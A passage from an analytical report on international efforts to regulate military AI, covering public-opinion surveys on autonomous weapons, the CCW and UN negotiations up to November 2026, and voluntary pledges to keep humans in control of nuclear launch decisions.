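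Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). According to Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), she objected that the scenarios all favoured the weapons and that researchers measuring conscience should not prompt people. Horowitz replied that opposition was the starting point, so only favourable information could test how strong it was. He also acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample, not a representative one.

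Carpenter's method is better for recording people's first reaction, but Horowitz's is more useful for judging whether a ban would keep its support, because a government that wanted the weapons would make the arguments he tested.

Horowitz has also said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. A student newspaper, The Colgate Maroon-News, reported the remark in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, so it is weaker evidence than a published result.

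The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* shows more clearly how large such shifts are. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, then chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The first percentage below is the study's own, and the others are rough estimates from its published odds ratios.

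| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7 per cent |
| Equal for both drones | About 13 per cent |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | About 60 per cent |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 65 per cent |

A small advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to turn the tiny minority who preferred the autonomous drone into a majority. A larger advantage made no significant difference, and roughly a third of respondents still preferred human control. A separate survey of 300 other Americans helps explain the initial reluctance. On average, they guessed that the risk of error was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one.

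Accountability mattered less. Telling some participants that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, 57 per cent of respondents thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed.

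The experiment supports Rosert and Sauer's warning that opposition based on errors could fade as the weapons improve. It offers less support for their remedy, although it measured people's existing concern for dignity and did not test whether a campaign could increase it. When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons in 2020, 66 per cent said the weapons would cross a moral line and only 42 per cent mentioned technical failures. The reasons people give in a poll may not reliably predict what would change their minds.

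More recent polling shows the same unease about machines that kill, but not general hostility to military AI. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Support would probably have been lower for a weapon designed to attack.

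The survey also measured how strongly people believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. People who believed this more strongly were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but the belief was almost unrelated to their views on military AI overall. Optimism about AI in general was a much better predictor of support, even for the fully autonomous system. A campaign against machines that kill therefore cannot count on the same public support if it expands to software that recommends targets to people.

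In some of the countries surveyed (Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland), people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. This agrees with Horowitz's remark about adversaries, though the survey cannot show that distrust caused the support. Finland's government had already left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia.

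## Autonomous weapons: the negotiations up to November 2026

Members of the CCW, the convention that contains the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. A month earlier, 163 governments had voted at the United Nations for negotiations on new rules. The two results differ largely because the UN General Assembly decides by majority and the CCW by consensus.

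### From the first meetings to the failure of 2021

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member state can take part. The group drafts and recommends, but the members decide at their own meetings, the most important of which is a review conference every five years.

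In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for any decision to use one. The principles do not ban any weapons. Russia and the United States could easily accept them because both already said that existing law covered autonomous weapons.

At the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law, although China wanted it to restrict only the use of the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia did not want to commit itself in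 advance, while the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law already required.

The conference gave the experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures". Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes.

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them show how many governments support a proposal. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

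| Year | What the resolution asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Action on the risks of autonomous weapons | More than 160 for |
| 2024 | A General Assembly meeting on the subject | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining (full Assembly) |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 for, 5 against (First Committee) |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining (First Committee) |

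The figures come from Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*, Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), Stop Killer Robots (2025) and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Small changes from year to year mean little, because the totals come from different stages and depend partly on who was present.

In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. The United States and Israel joined them in 2025 and voted against again in 2026. This may be partly because the later resolutions called for more, since a government can agree to a meeting and still refuse negotiations. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

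The 163 votes also overstate the support for a binding treaty. At the Geneva conference a month later, about 100 countries wanted binding rules. The CCW has only 128 members, which accounts for some of the difference. Voting for negotiations is also easier than accepting a particular legal obligation.

### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the experts a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft that delegates revised over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

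A December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. As Sauer had recommended, this defines the weapon by its functions instead of listing forbidden machines.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it to the CCW's members the following week, and a machine transcript of the session, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary. Besides a description of the weapons, the text includes:

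- confirmation that the laws of war apply, with related prohibitions and restrictions
- a requirement of human judgement and control sufficient to comply with the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, so that its users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Delegates reached consensus partly by cutting text that some of them disliked. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft at the September session. They removed a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

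The deleted requirement would probably have changed military practice the most. The general duty of human control remained, but Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form the control takes. On that reading, an army could comply without changing anything. Still, every CCW member, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, had now accepted a common description of the weapon and a common list of topics. Without those, negotiators would have had to start with definitions.

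### The week in Geneva

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, which they wanted to finish within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States had suggested five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments could agree on a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the mine ban took.

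The ICRC wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called, asked for much the same.

On the first morning Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and charities. Without Russia's agreement, the conference could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Its objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place in closed sessions. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president about the exclusion of several states that are not CCW members.

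In September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law applied fully, that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that the weapons had large advantages. The United States also opposed binding rules, but diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation had looked for a compromise and that Russia had not acted in good faith. One diplomat said that by Friday only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations.

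Reports disagree on where several other governments stood. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's article, lists European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or open to one. It also says that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, South Korea and Japan opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Both can be true only if some of those governments were willing to discuss a protocol without supporting one. Support for binding rules was therefore weaker among countries with advanced arms industries than the overall count suggests.

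### What the new mandate requires

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday with a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The table compares this mandate with those of 2021 and 2023.

| Agreed in | Task of the experts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" | Ten days in 2022 |
| 2023 | Formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" | 2024 to 2026 |
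| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, alongside other possible measures | 2027 and 2028 |

Under the new mandate, the instrument is to cover how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states implement those laws. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that the experts are expected to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. A recommendation for a protocol would also need consensus.

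The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak reports that it was replaced with "develop", while the wire reports and UN officials use "elaborate". Avoiding "negotiate" lets a government help write the text without accepting that the aim is a treaty.

The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate". Over five years, the output required of the experts changed from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and then to the instrument itself. That is real progress, though each mandate postponed the decision on binding force. The emphasis on applying existing law also suits opponents of a treaty, since the United States wanted a text of that kind in 2021.

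A vague mandate can still lead to a strong result, since the mandate behind the laser protocol never mentioned lasers. But the only open opponent of that protocol had little need for the weapon, and neither Russia nor the United States appears to think it can do without autonomous weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She said the path to such a treaty "is still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and urged states to deliver what 163 of them had called for in New York (ICRC, 2026).

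Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", as Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports.

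Nakamitsu is right that governments have now agreed for the first time to write an instrument. The campaigners' complaint is stronger on restraint, because the mandate does not limit any weapon and a government that opposed binding rules in November can keep opposing them until 2028.

### How the consensus rule shapes the result

Under consensus, a government that prefers the existing situation can block an agreement without persuading anyone else. The others must then offer it something or accept no agreement. Russia used this power over the agenda and the list of participants as well as the text. Because only five days were available, time spent on procedure also helped the governments that wanted a more limited outcome.

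The rule makes it hard to know what other governments want. The United States could appear conciliatory while Russia blocked a treaty that neither of them supported. A government can also support a treaty with little risk of being bound by it if it expects Russia to block it. The supporters, about 100 in number, have never had to decide on a finished text that would oblige them to give up a planned weapon.

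Defenders of the consensus rule argue that it brings the necessary states into the same agreement. Russia, whose veto in the CCW gives it an interest in keeping the talks there, told the September meeting that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive. But Britain also called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work, and In den Bosch pointed to the agreed elements as evidence that the forum still has value. Even if the text is weak, Russian and American delegates helped to write it, which makes it harder for either government to dismiss later.

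The CCW's members have not agreed to restrict another type of weapon since they amended the mine rules in 1996. They did adopt a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, which Antena 3 overlooks when it says the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

### The case for a treaty made elsewhere

In 2021, Human Rights Watch had already called for another forum, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Clare Conboy, a spokeswoman for the campaign, said the same year that she expected countries such as New Zealand and Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN. In 2026, both countries were still among the seven states asking the CCW to begin negotiations.

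They have two alternatives. A group of willing states could hold its own conference, as Canada and Norway did for the earlier treaties. Or the General Assembly could vote by majority to open negotiations, which would include UN members that have not joined the CCW. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated through the General Assembly, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Supporters argue that a treaty would let most governments agree on a standard without waiting for Russia. The willing states could then put pressure on the others, as they had with mines, Stern reported in 2021. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) gave the main objection, that a ban by dozens of countries would help little if none of them produced the weapons.

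That objection applied less to the cluster munitions treaty because Britain, France and Germany joined it. The same three states reportedly opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Unless they change position, a separate treaty would start with fewer of the states that matter.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to monitor than the mine ban. A drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved its last attack, so members would have trouble shaming non-members for breaking the treaty's rules.

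A separate treaty could still bind its members' purchases and exports, and give campaigners a rule to cite. It might later attract states that fear others will acquire the weapons. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Concern about proliferation helped persuade militaries to support the ban on blinding lasers. If the 2028 deadline passes without a text, the argument for waiting in the CCW will be much weaker. Starting a rival process before then would give Russia an excuse to stop cooperating and might divide the countries that want a treaty.

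### What has happened on the battlefield

By the time of the conference, campaigners were describing autonomous weapons as a present danger. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said killer robots "are already here", and Brazil's delegate said they were no longer weapons of the future. Yet Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

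These statements partly describe different things. The Harpy, for example, attacks radars, not people. In many newer systems, software does some of the targeting and a person does the rest. If a pilot chooses a tank and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the radio link, the drone has some autonomy but is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva.

| War | What the evidence supports | What remains a claim or unknown |
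|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | UN investigators reported that an autonomous drone attack might have occurred | Whether a drone chose and killed a person without human approval |
| Ukraine | Operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones without piloting each one | How often, if ever, a drone selects a target by itself |
| Gaza and Iran | Israel and the United States used AI to help pick targets for many thousands of strikes | How carefully people checked each target |

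The Libyan case became public in March 2021. It made that year's talks more urgent, according to a Reuters report relayed in Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*. The investigators described drones that could attack without a data link to their operators, but did not establish that any drone had killed someone in that way.

Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator but say that a person will still decide on each strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. The manufacturers have reasons to reassure the public, and their promise about future designs does not show what soldiers do when the radio link fails. The campaigners making allegations about Russia have the opposite incentive, because they want a treaty, and they cannot inspect the weapons' software.

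The use of AI in Gaza and Iran is better documented but falls mostly outside the Geneva talks. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. If a person approves each target, the system is not an autonomous weapon, however short the review. A rule limited to weapons that attack without any human involvement would not cover this kind of targeting, so the deleted requirement for a human check mattered.

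Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The armies that hold the relevant records seldom have a reason to publish them.

### Norms set by practice

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, norms begin with people who argue for a rule in public. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that norms can also form without such a debate. They hold that armies change the standard of acceptable force by developing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. In their view, soldiers and engineers settle through their daily work what human control means, while diplomats are still discussing it.

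Their main example is air defence. Systems such as Patriot detect and classify an incoming object faster than people can, and leave the crew seconds to accept or reject the result. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles, killing three airmen. A person was formally in charge both times. Armies kept using such systems, and this limited supervision came to seem normal.

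The practice then affected the negotiations, where some governments tried to keep existing air defences out of the debate. Once diplomats accept such systems, a few seconds of supervision becomes a precedent for sufficient human control. Russia's demand that each state choose its own form of control would have a similar effect, because every army's present practice would count as compliance.

The theory is open to the same charge of circular reasoning as Finnemore and Sikkink's account. Armies may simply find the weapon useful. Better evidence comes from officials citing earlier practice to justify a new weapon, as they have done with air defences.

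Governments can still ban a weapon after it has been widely used. They banned gas again in 1925, after years of heavy use in the First World War. This may have been possible because gas was widely known and most people already thought it wrong. But few people know how a missile battery divides the work between its crew and its computer, so they are less likely to object before the arrangement becomes routine.

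### Whether deployment closes the window

The ICRC argued in an advocacy paper for the 2026 conference that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies deploy them widely. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and the record offers some support for it. By 2026 the military powers had seen drones and targeting software used in several wars, and their delegates cut the requirement that would have slowed such software.

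But the main opponents' positions have hardly changed. Russia and the United States also rejected binding rules in 2021, when there was far less combat experience to learn from. If wider use had ended the chance of agreement, they should have been more willing to accept rules beforehand, and there is little sign that they were. These two states may never have been open to binding rules, and wider use seems to have hardened opposition that already existed.

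War may instead supply the evidence that earlier talks lacked. By campaigners' counts, support for new law grew from 40 countries at the 2021 conference to more than 95 at the 2026 conference, as the weapons became less hypothetical. The increase may have other causes, including years of lobbying and the Secretary-General's deadline, and it included few of the major military powers. Evidence of harm also remains limited, because hospitals cannot distinguish victims of autonomous drones from victims of piloted ones.

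So far, armies have learned more from deployment about the usefulness of autonomous weapons than the public has about their dangers. Armies see immediately whether a drone gets through jamming, while outsiders may need years to find out who or what chose its target. Unless governments are required to keep and disclose records of such attacks, waiting for more evidence will tend to favour opponents of a treaty.

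Governments can ban a weapon that armies already rely on, as they did with mines. But many armies had substitutes for mines, and they have no obvious substitute for a drone that keeps working through jamming.

The ICRC's narrower proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, has a better chance of being adopted than a general limit on autonomy. If experts are right that no attack by such a weapon had been confirmed by August 2026, armies do not yet depend on them, much as they did not depend on blinding lasers in 1995. Armies would keep missile defences and drones that attack equipment. The distinction between targeting people and targeting equipment would still be hard to maintain, because a drone that attacks a truck also kills the driver, and the same software can often be trained to recognise either trucks or people.

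## Voluntary pledges on military AI and nuclear launch decisions

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India, six of the nine nuclear-armed states, have said in separate statements that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the narrowest restriction on military AI that major powers have accepted. No treaty makes these statements binding, and no inspectors check them. Governments have also made broader voluntary promises about military AI, but the largest military powers have supported these less.

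### What each government has promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint UN paper to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a similar statement when they met on 16 November 2024. Russia followed in 2026, in a report to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This appears to be the first Russian statement of the kind, according to Strategic Simplicity's newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* (2026). India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that it supported the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

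| Year | Government | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | Russia | Nuclear matters in general, with human judgement decisive |
| 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
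| 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The 2022 promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. An officer who reports incoming missiles is informing a decision, so the 2022 wording could cover early warning and intelligence analysis. Under the 2024 wording, a government could automate all of that work and still keep its promise, as long as a person made the final choice.

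The United States has also put part of the principle into law, in 2024 legislation declaring it US policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them.

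### The General Assembly vote

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, the networks that detect an attack, help leaders plan a response and carry their orders. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a nuclear decision by itself, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply these policies.

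The Assembly voted at the same time on a second resolution, which was about military AI in general. The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Military AI in general | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Four of the nine had already promised human control in their own words.

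Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, collected the reasons governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan objected that the resolution did not cover other nuclear risks from AI or differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems.

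Mennesson and Harjani, writing for a Singapore research school, think the opponents feared that even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, but the Western governments' objection also suggests a more practical motive, since the resolution covered not only the launch decision but also systems in which these governments want to use AI.

Russia's behaviour supports Mennesson and Harjani's explanation. A few months after voting against the resolution, Russia published a statement close to the one the Assembly had requested, but did not explain how it keeps people in control. It seems to have objected more to other governments setting the rule than to the principle.

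The broader resolution probably won more votes because it asked only for an exchange of views in Geneva in 2026. Those talks were inconclusive, according to Kimball. The Assembly also put nuclear command systems back on its agenda for autumn 2026.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the meeting had still influenced them, citing a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law for test victims. Her evidence is mainly the timing of these measures, and neither restricts how a government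 runs its nuclear forces.

### Why this promise was easier to make

Only the nine states with nuclear weapons have to keep the pledge on nuclear launch decisions, whereas almost any army could acquire an autonomous drone. The pledge also builds on the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision also requires these governments to give up little, so the pledge is weak evidence of a norm's power. Few leaders would want a computer to make the most consequential decision they could ever face. Britain and France described human control as long-standing policy, and Russia called its own approach a constant, so by their own account they had nothing to dismantle.

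Fear of an accident also gives each government a reason to keep software away from its own launch decision, even if its rivals don't comply. A country whose computer launched missiles by mistake would probably suffer nuclear retaliation. Restraint on gas, by contrast, depended partly on reciprocity.

These incentives could change. Kimball warns that AI could help a country track its rivals' nuclear forces, and that autonomous weapons might threaten those forces. He expects this to tempt governments to strike first or build more weapons. Some governments could also become more willing to automate retaliation if they feared losing their weapons before a leader had time to decide. Fear of invasion similarly made landmines more valuable to Finland and Poland.

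### Warning, analysis and advice

The US Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of human involvement, according to *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025). With a human "in the loop", a person authorises each attack. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself but a person can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts by itself and no one can override it. In the nuclear pledges, states promise to keep a human in the loop, at least for the final decision.

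Before a person decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, software may have detected an apparent attack, rated how reliable the evidence is and suggested responses. An error at any of these stages could mislead that person.

Early warning is difficult for AI partly because developers have little relevant data for training and testing models. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system may perform well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the system's training data so that it ignores certain threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis.

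Using AI for analysis carries a different risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that AI might combine information from many sources into a picture that gives leaders false confidence. They would see a clear conclusion without the doubts attached to each source.

Software might then give a president a list of strikes to choose from. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, a habit called automation bias. A president with a few minutes to choose could technically be in control while relying almost entirely on options and evidence that software had selected.

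In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. The command also has other work, so this doesn't mean that AI recommends nuclear strikes. But because the command already uses AI in this way, American officials would resist a rule that kept AI out of nuclear command systems altogether.

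Kimball proposes more specific limits. Governments would physically separate early-warning software from launch controls, so that an error alone could not start an attack. They would not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to revise those targets during a war. They would also regularly tell a standing group of experts how they use AI in command systems.

Physical separation is the most promising of these limits, because a missing connection is easier to define than "meaningful" control. It would prevent an automatic launch, but a president could still order a launch because of a false warning. The limit on targeting would address part of that danger, but militaries would find it harder to accept because they would lose advice they may want.

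None of the pledges comes with verification. Inspectors who could trace how a warning reaches the president would also learn how an enemy might interrupt it. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the inspections proposed in 1946. Strategic Simplicity notes that Russia's 2026 report disputes that more transparency reliably reduces nuclear risks, and argues that it could increase them.

The lack of inspections matters more for warning and advice than for the launch decision. Governments have their own reasons to keep control of the launch decision, but each may fear that a rival's warning and advice software will give the rival a speed advantage, and has no way to check.

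### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines for governments. The original text included the nuclear promise, in the same broad wording the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022. The current version leaves out this concrete promise.

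Governments have held a separate series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Kimball says the summits have done important work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support. He also thinks they cover too many subjects, from AI safety to autonomous weapons, to make much progress on nuclear risks.

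In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) count at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI. They report that critics faulted both the American declaration and the REAIM call to action for failing to define "responsible" AI. They argue that future norms need more technical and operational detail. Sweijs also advises a Dutch-sponsored commission on governing military AI.

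Russia makes the same complaint about the word "responsible", but for a different purpose. In a June paper for the UN talks, the Russian Federation (2026) asked who would decide whether a country's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria. It called the REAIM summits "destructive" and described them as a substitute for real negotiations between governments. In its view, a small group of leading countries would write rules that suited themselves and impose them on everyone else.

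The question about criteria is fair, but Russia's own standard is no clearer. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control, which need not be direct. A state could meet this standard by limiting the types of target, testing the system or training its operators. Russia also rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as too subjective for international talks, yet it lists greater reliability among the ways to keep human control.

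Russia supports talks in the UN Disarmament Commission and among the CCW's experts, provided governments proceed by consensus. It opposes a new UN working group, citing the UN's shortage of money. It also says talk of bans or restrictions is premature until governments agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI. These conditions would let Russia take part in talks for years without accepting a limit.

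The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. According to the United Nations, the only other countries to vote against the 2025 resolution were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States said the measure risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), although the resolution provided only for a three-day exchange of views and a summary of it.

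Diplomatic work on the American declaration has also stalled under the second Trump administration. A government can abandon a voluntary pledge by no longer acting on it, without the public notice and waiting period that the Mine Ban Treaty requires for withdrawal.

### Limits set by AI companies

Armies buy some of their AI from private companies, which can forbid certain uses in their contracts. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the US Department of Defense over which uses it would permit.

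The dispute suggests that such terms can matter to a military customer. The department had little reason to argue over a restriction unless it wanted the option to do what the restriction forbade, or objected to a supplier setting limits at all. But a company's refusal may not prevent the use, because the company controls only its own models and an army may be able to get a similar one elsewhere.

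A company's refusal would therefore restrict an army most when no other supplier could do the work, or when all the capable suppliers refused. Even then, it would do little to reassure a foreign rival. Russian officials cannot inspect how the Pentagon uses a model, and a contract between an American company and its government gives them no right to request that information.

Kimball says that the heads of AI companies have a moral responsibility to help but cannot be counted on, because they profit from the technology. He wants legislation and international agreements instead. In its June paper, Russia opposes international help with regulating companies and would leave the matter to each state. Under that approach, a limit set by a company would last only as long as its government tolerated it.

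### Whether pledges lead to binding rules

Supporters of voluntary pledges hope that governments will become used to a rule before accepting it as law. Critics fear that a pledge lets governments appear responsible while they avoid a treaty. Sweijs and Romansky say that informal norms can become law when governments write them into agreements, but that states can also engage in "norm signalling", claiming to support a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing what they do.

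The nuclear pledges have so far been followed by more pledges. The General Assembly cited the American-Chinese and French-British statements in its 2025 resolution and urged other governments to make similar ones. Russia and India then did so. This looks like the early spread of a norm, though the resolution may not have prompted their statements, and both countries were repeating a principle that required little of them.

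The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT could have put the principle into a joint text at the treaty's review conference in spring 2026. Strategic Simplicity had expressed hope that Russia's new statement would make this possible. The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The failure to agree is weak evidence against the nuclear pledge itself, because the governments were also divided over disarmament.

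The evidence that pledges displace treaties comes mainly from the wider debate on military AI. Kimball writes that the United States and its allies promoted voluntary guidelines instead of the binding rules many other countries wanted.

But the American government kept opposing binding rules after it lost interest in voluntary ones, most recently at the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. Russia rejected both the REAIM summits and new restrictions. If the voluntary declarations had been preventing a treaty, resistance to a treaty should have weakened as support for the declarations faded. It did not, so the more likely obstacle is that these governments want to keep their freedom to use AI. The declarations may still have made that position easier to defend.

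Voluntary rules can help produce treaties, as the IAEA's guidelines did after Chernobyl, but those guidelines dealt with practical steps. A promise to use AI "responsibly" is much less useful to treaty drafters than a rule that warning software must have no connection to launch controls.

Chang recommends pursuing binding bans on a few dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, alongside voluntary technical standards for the rest. A ban limited to the launch decision would add little to what six nuclear-armed states already say they do. But their refusal to support even a non-binding UN resolution suggests they would resist a treaty that let other countries judge their compliance.

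## Proposals to limit the most capable AI systems

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and no treaty limits what they may build. In 2023 campaigners asked for restraint in open letters. By the end of 2025 some of them had drafted a full treaty, with numerical limits, inspectors and penalties.

### From open letters to a deadline

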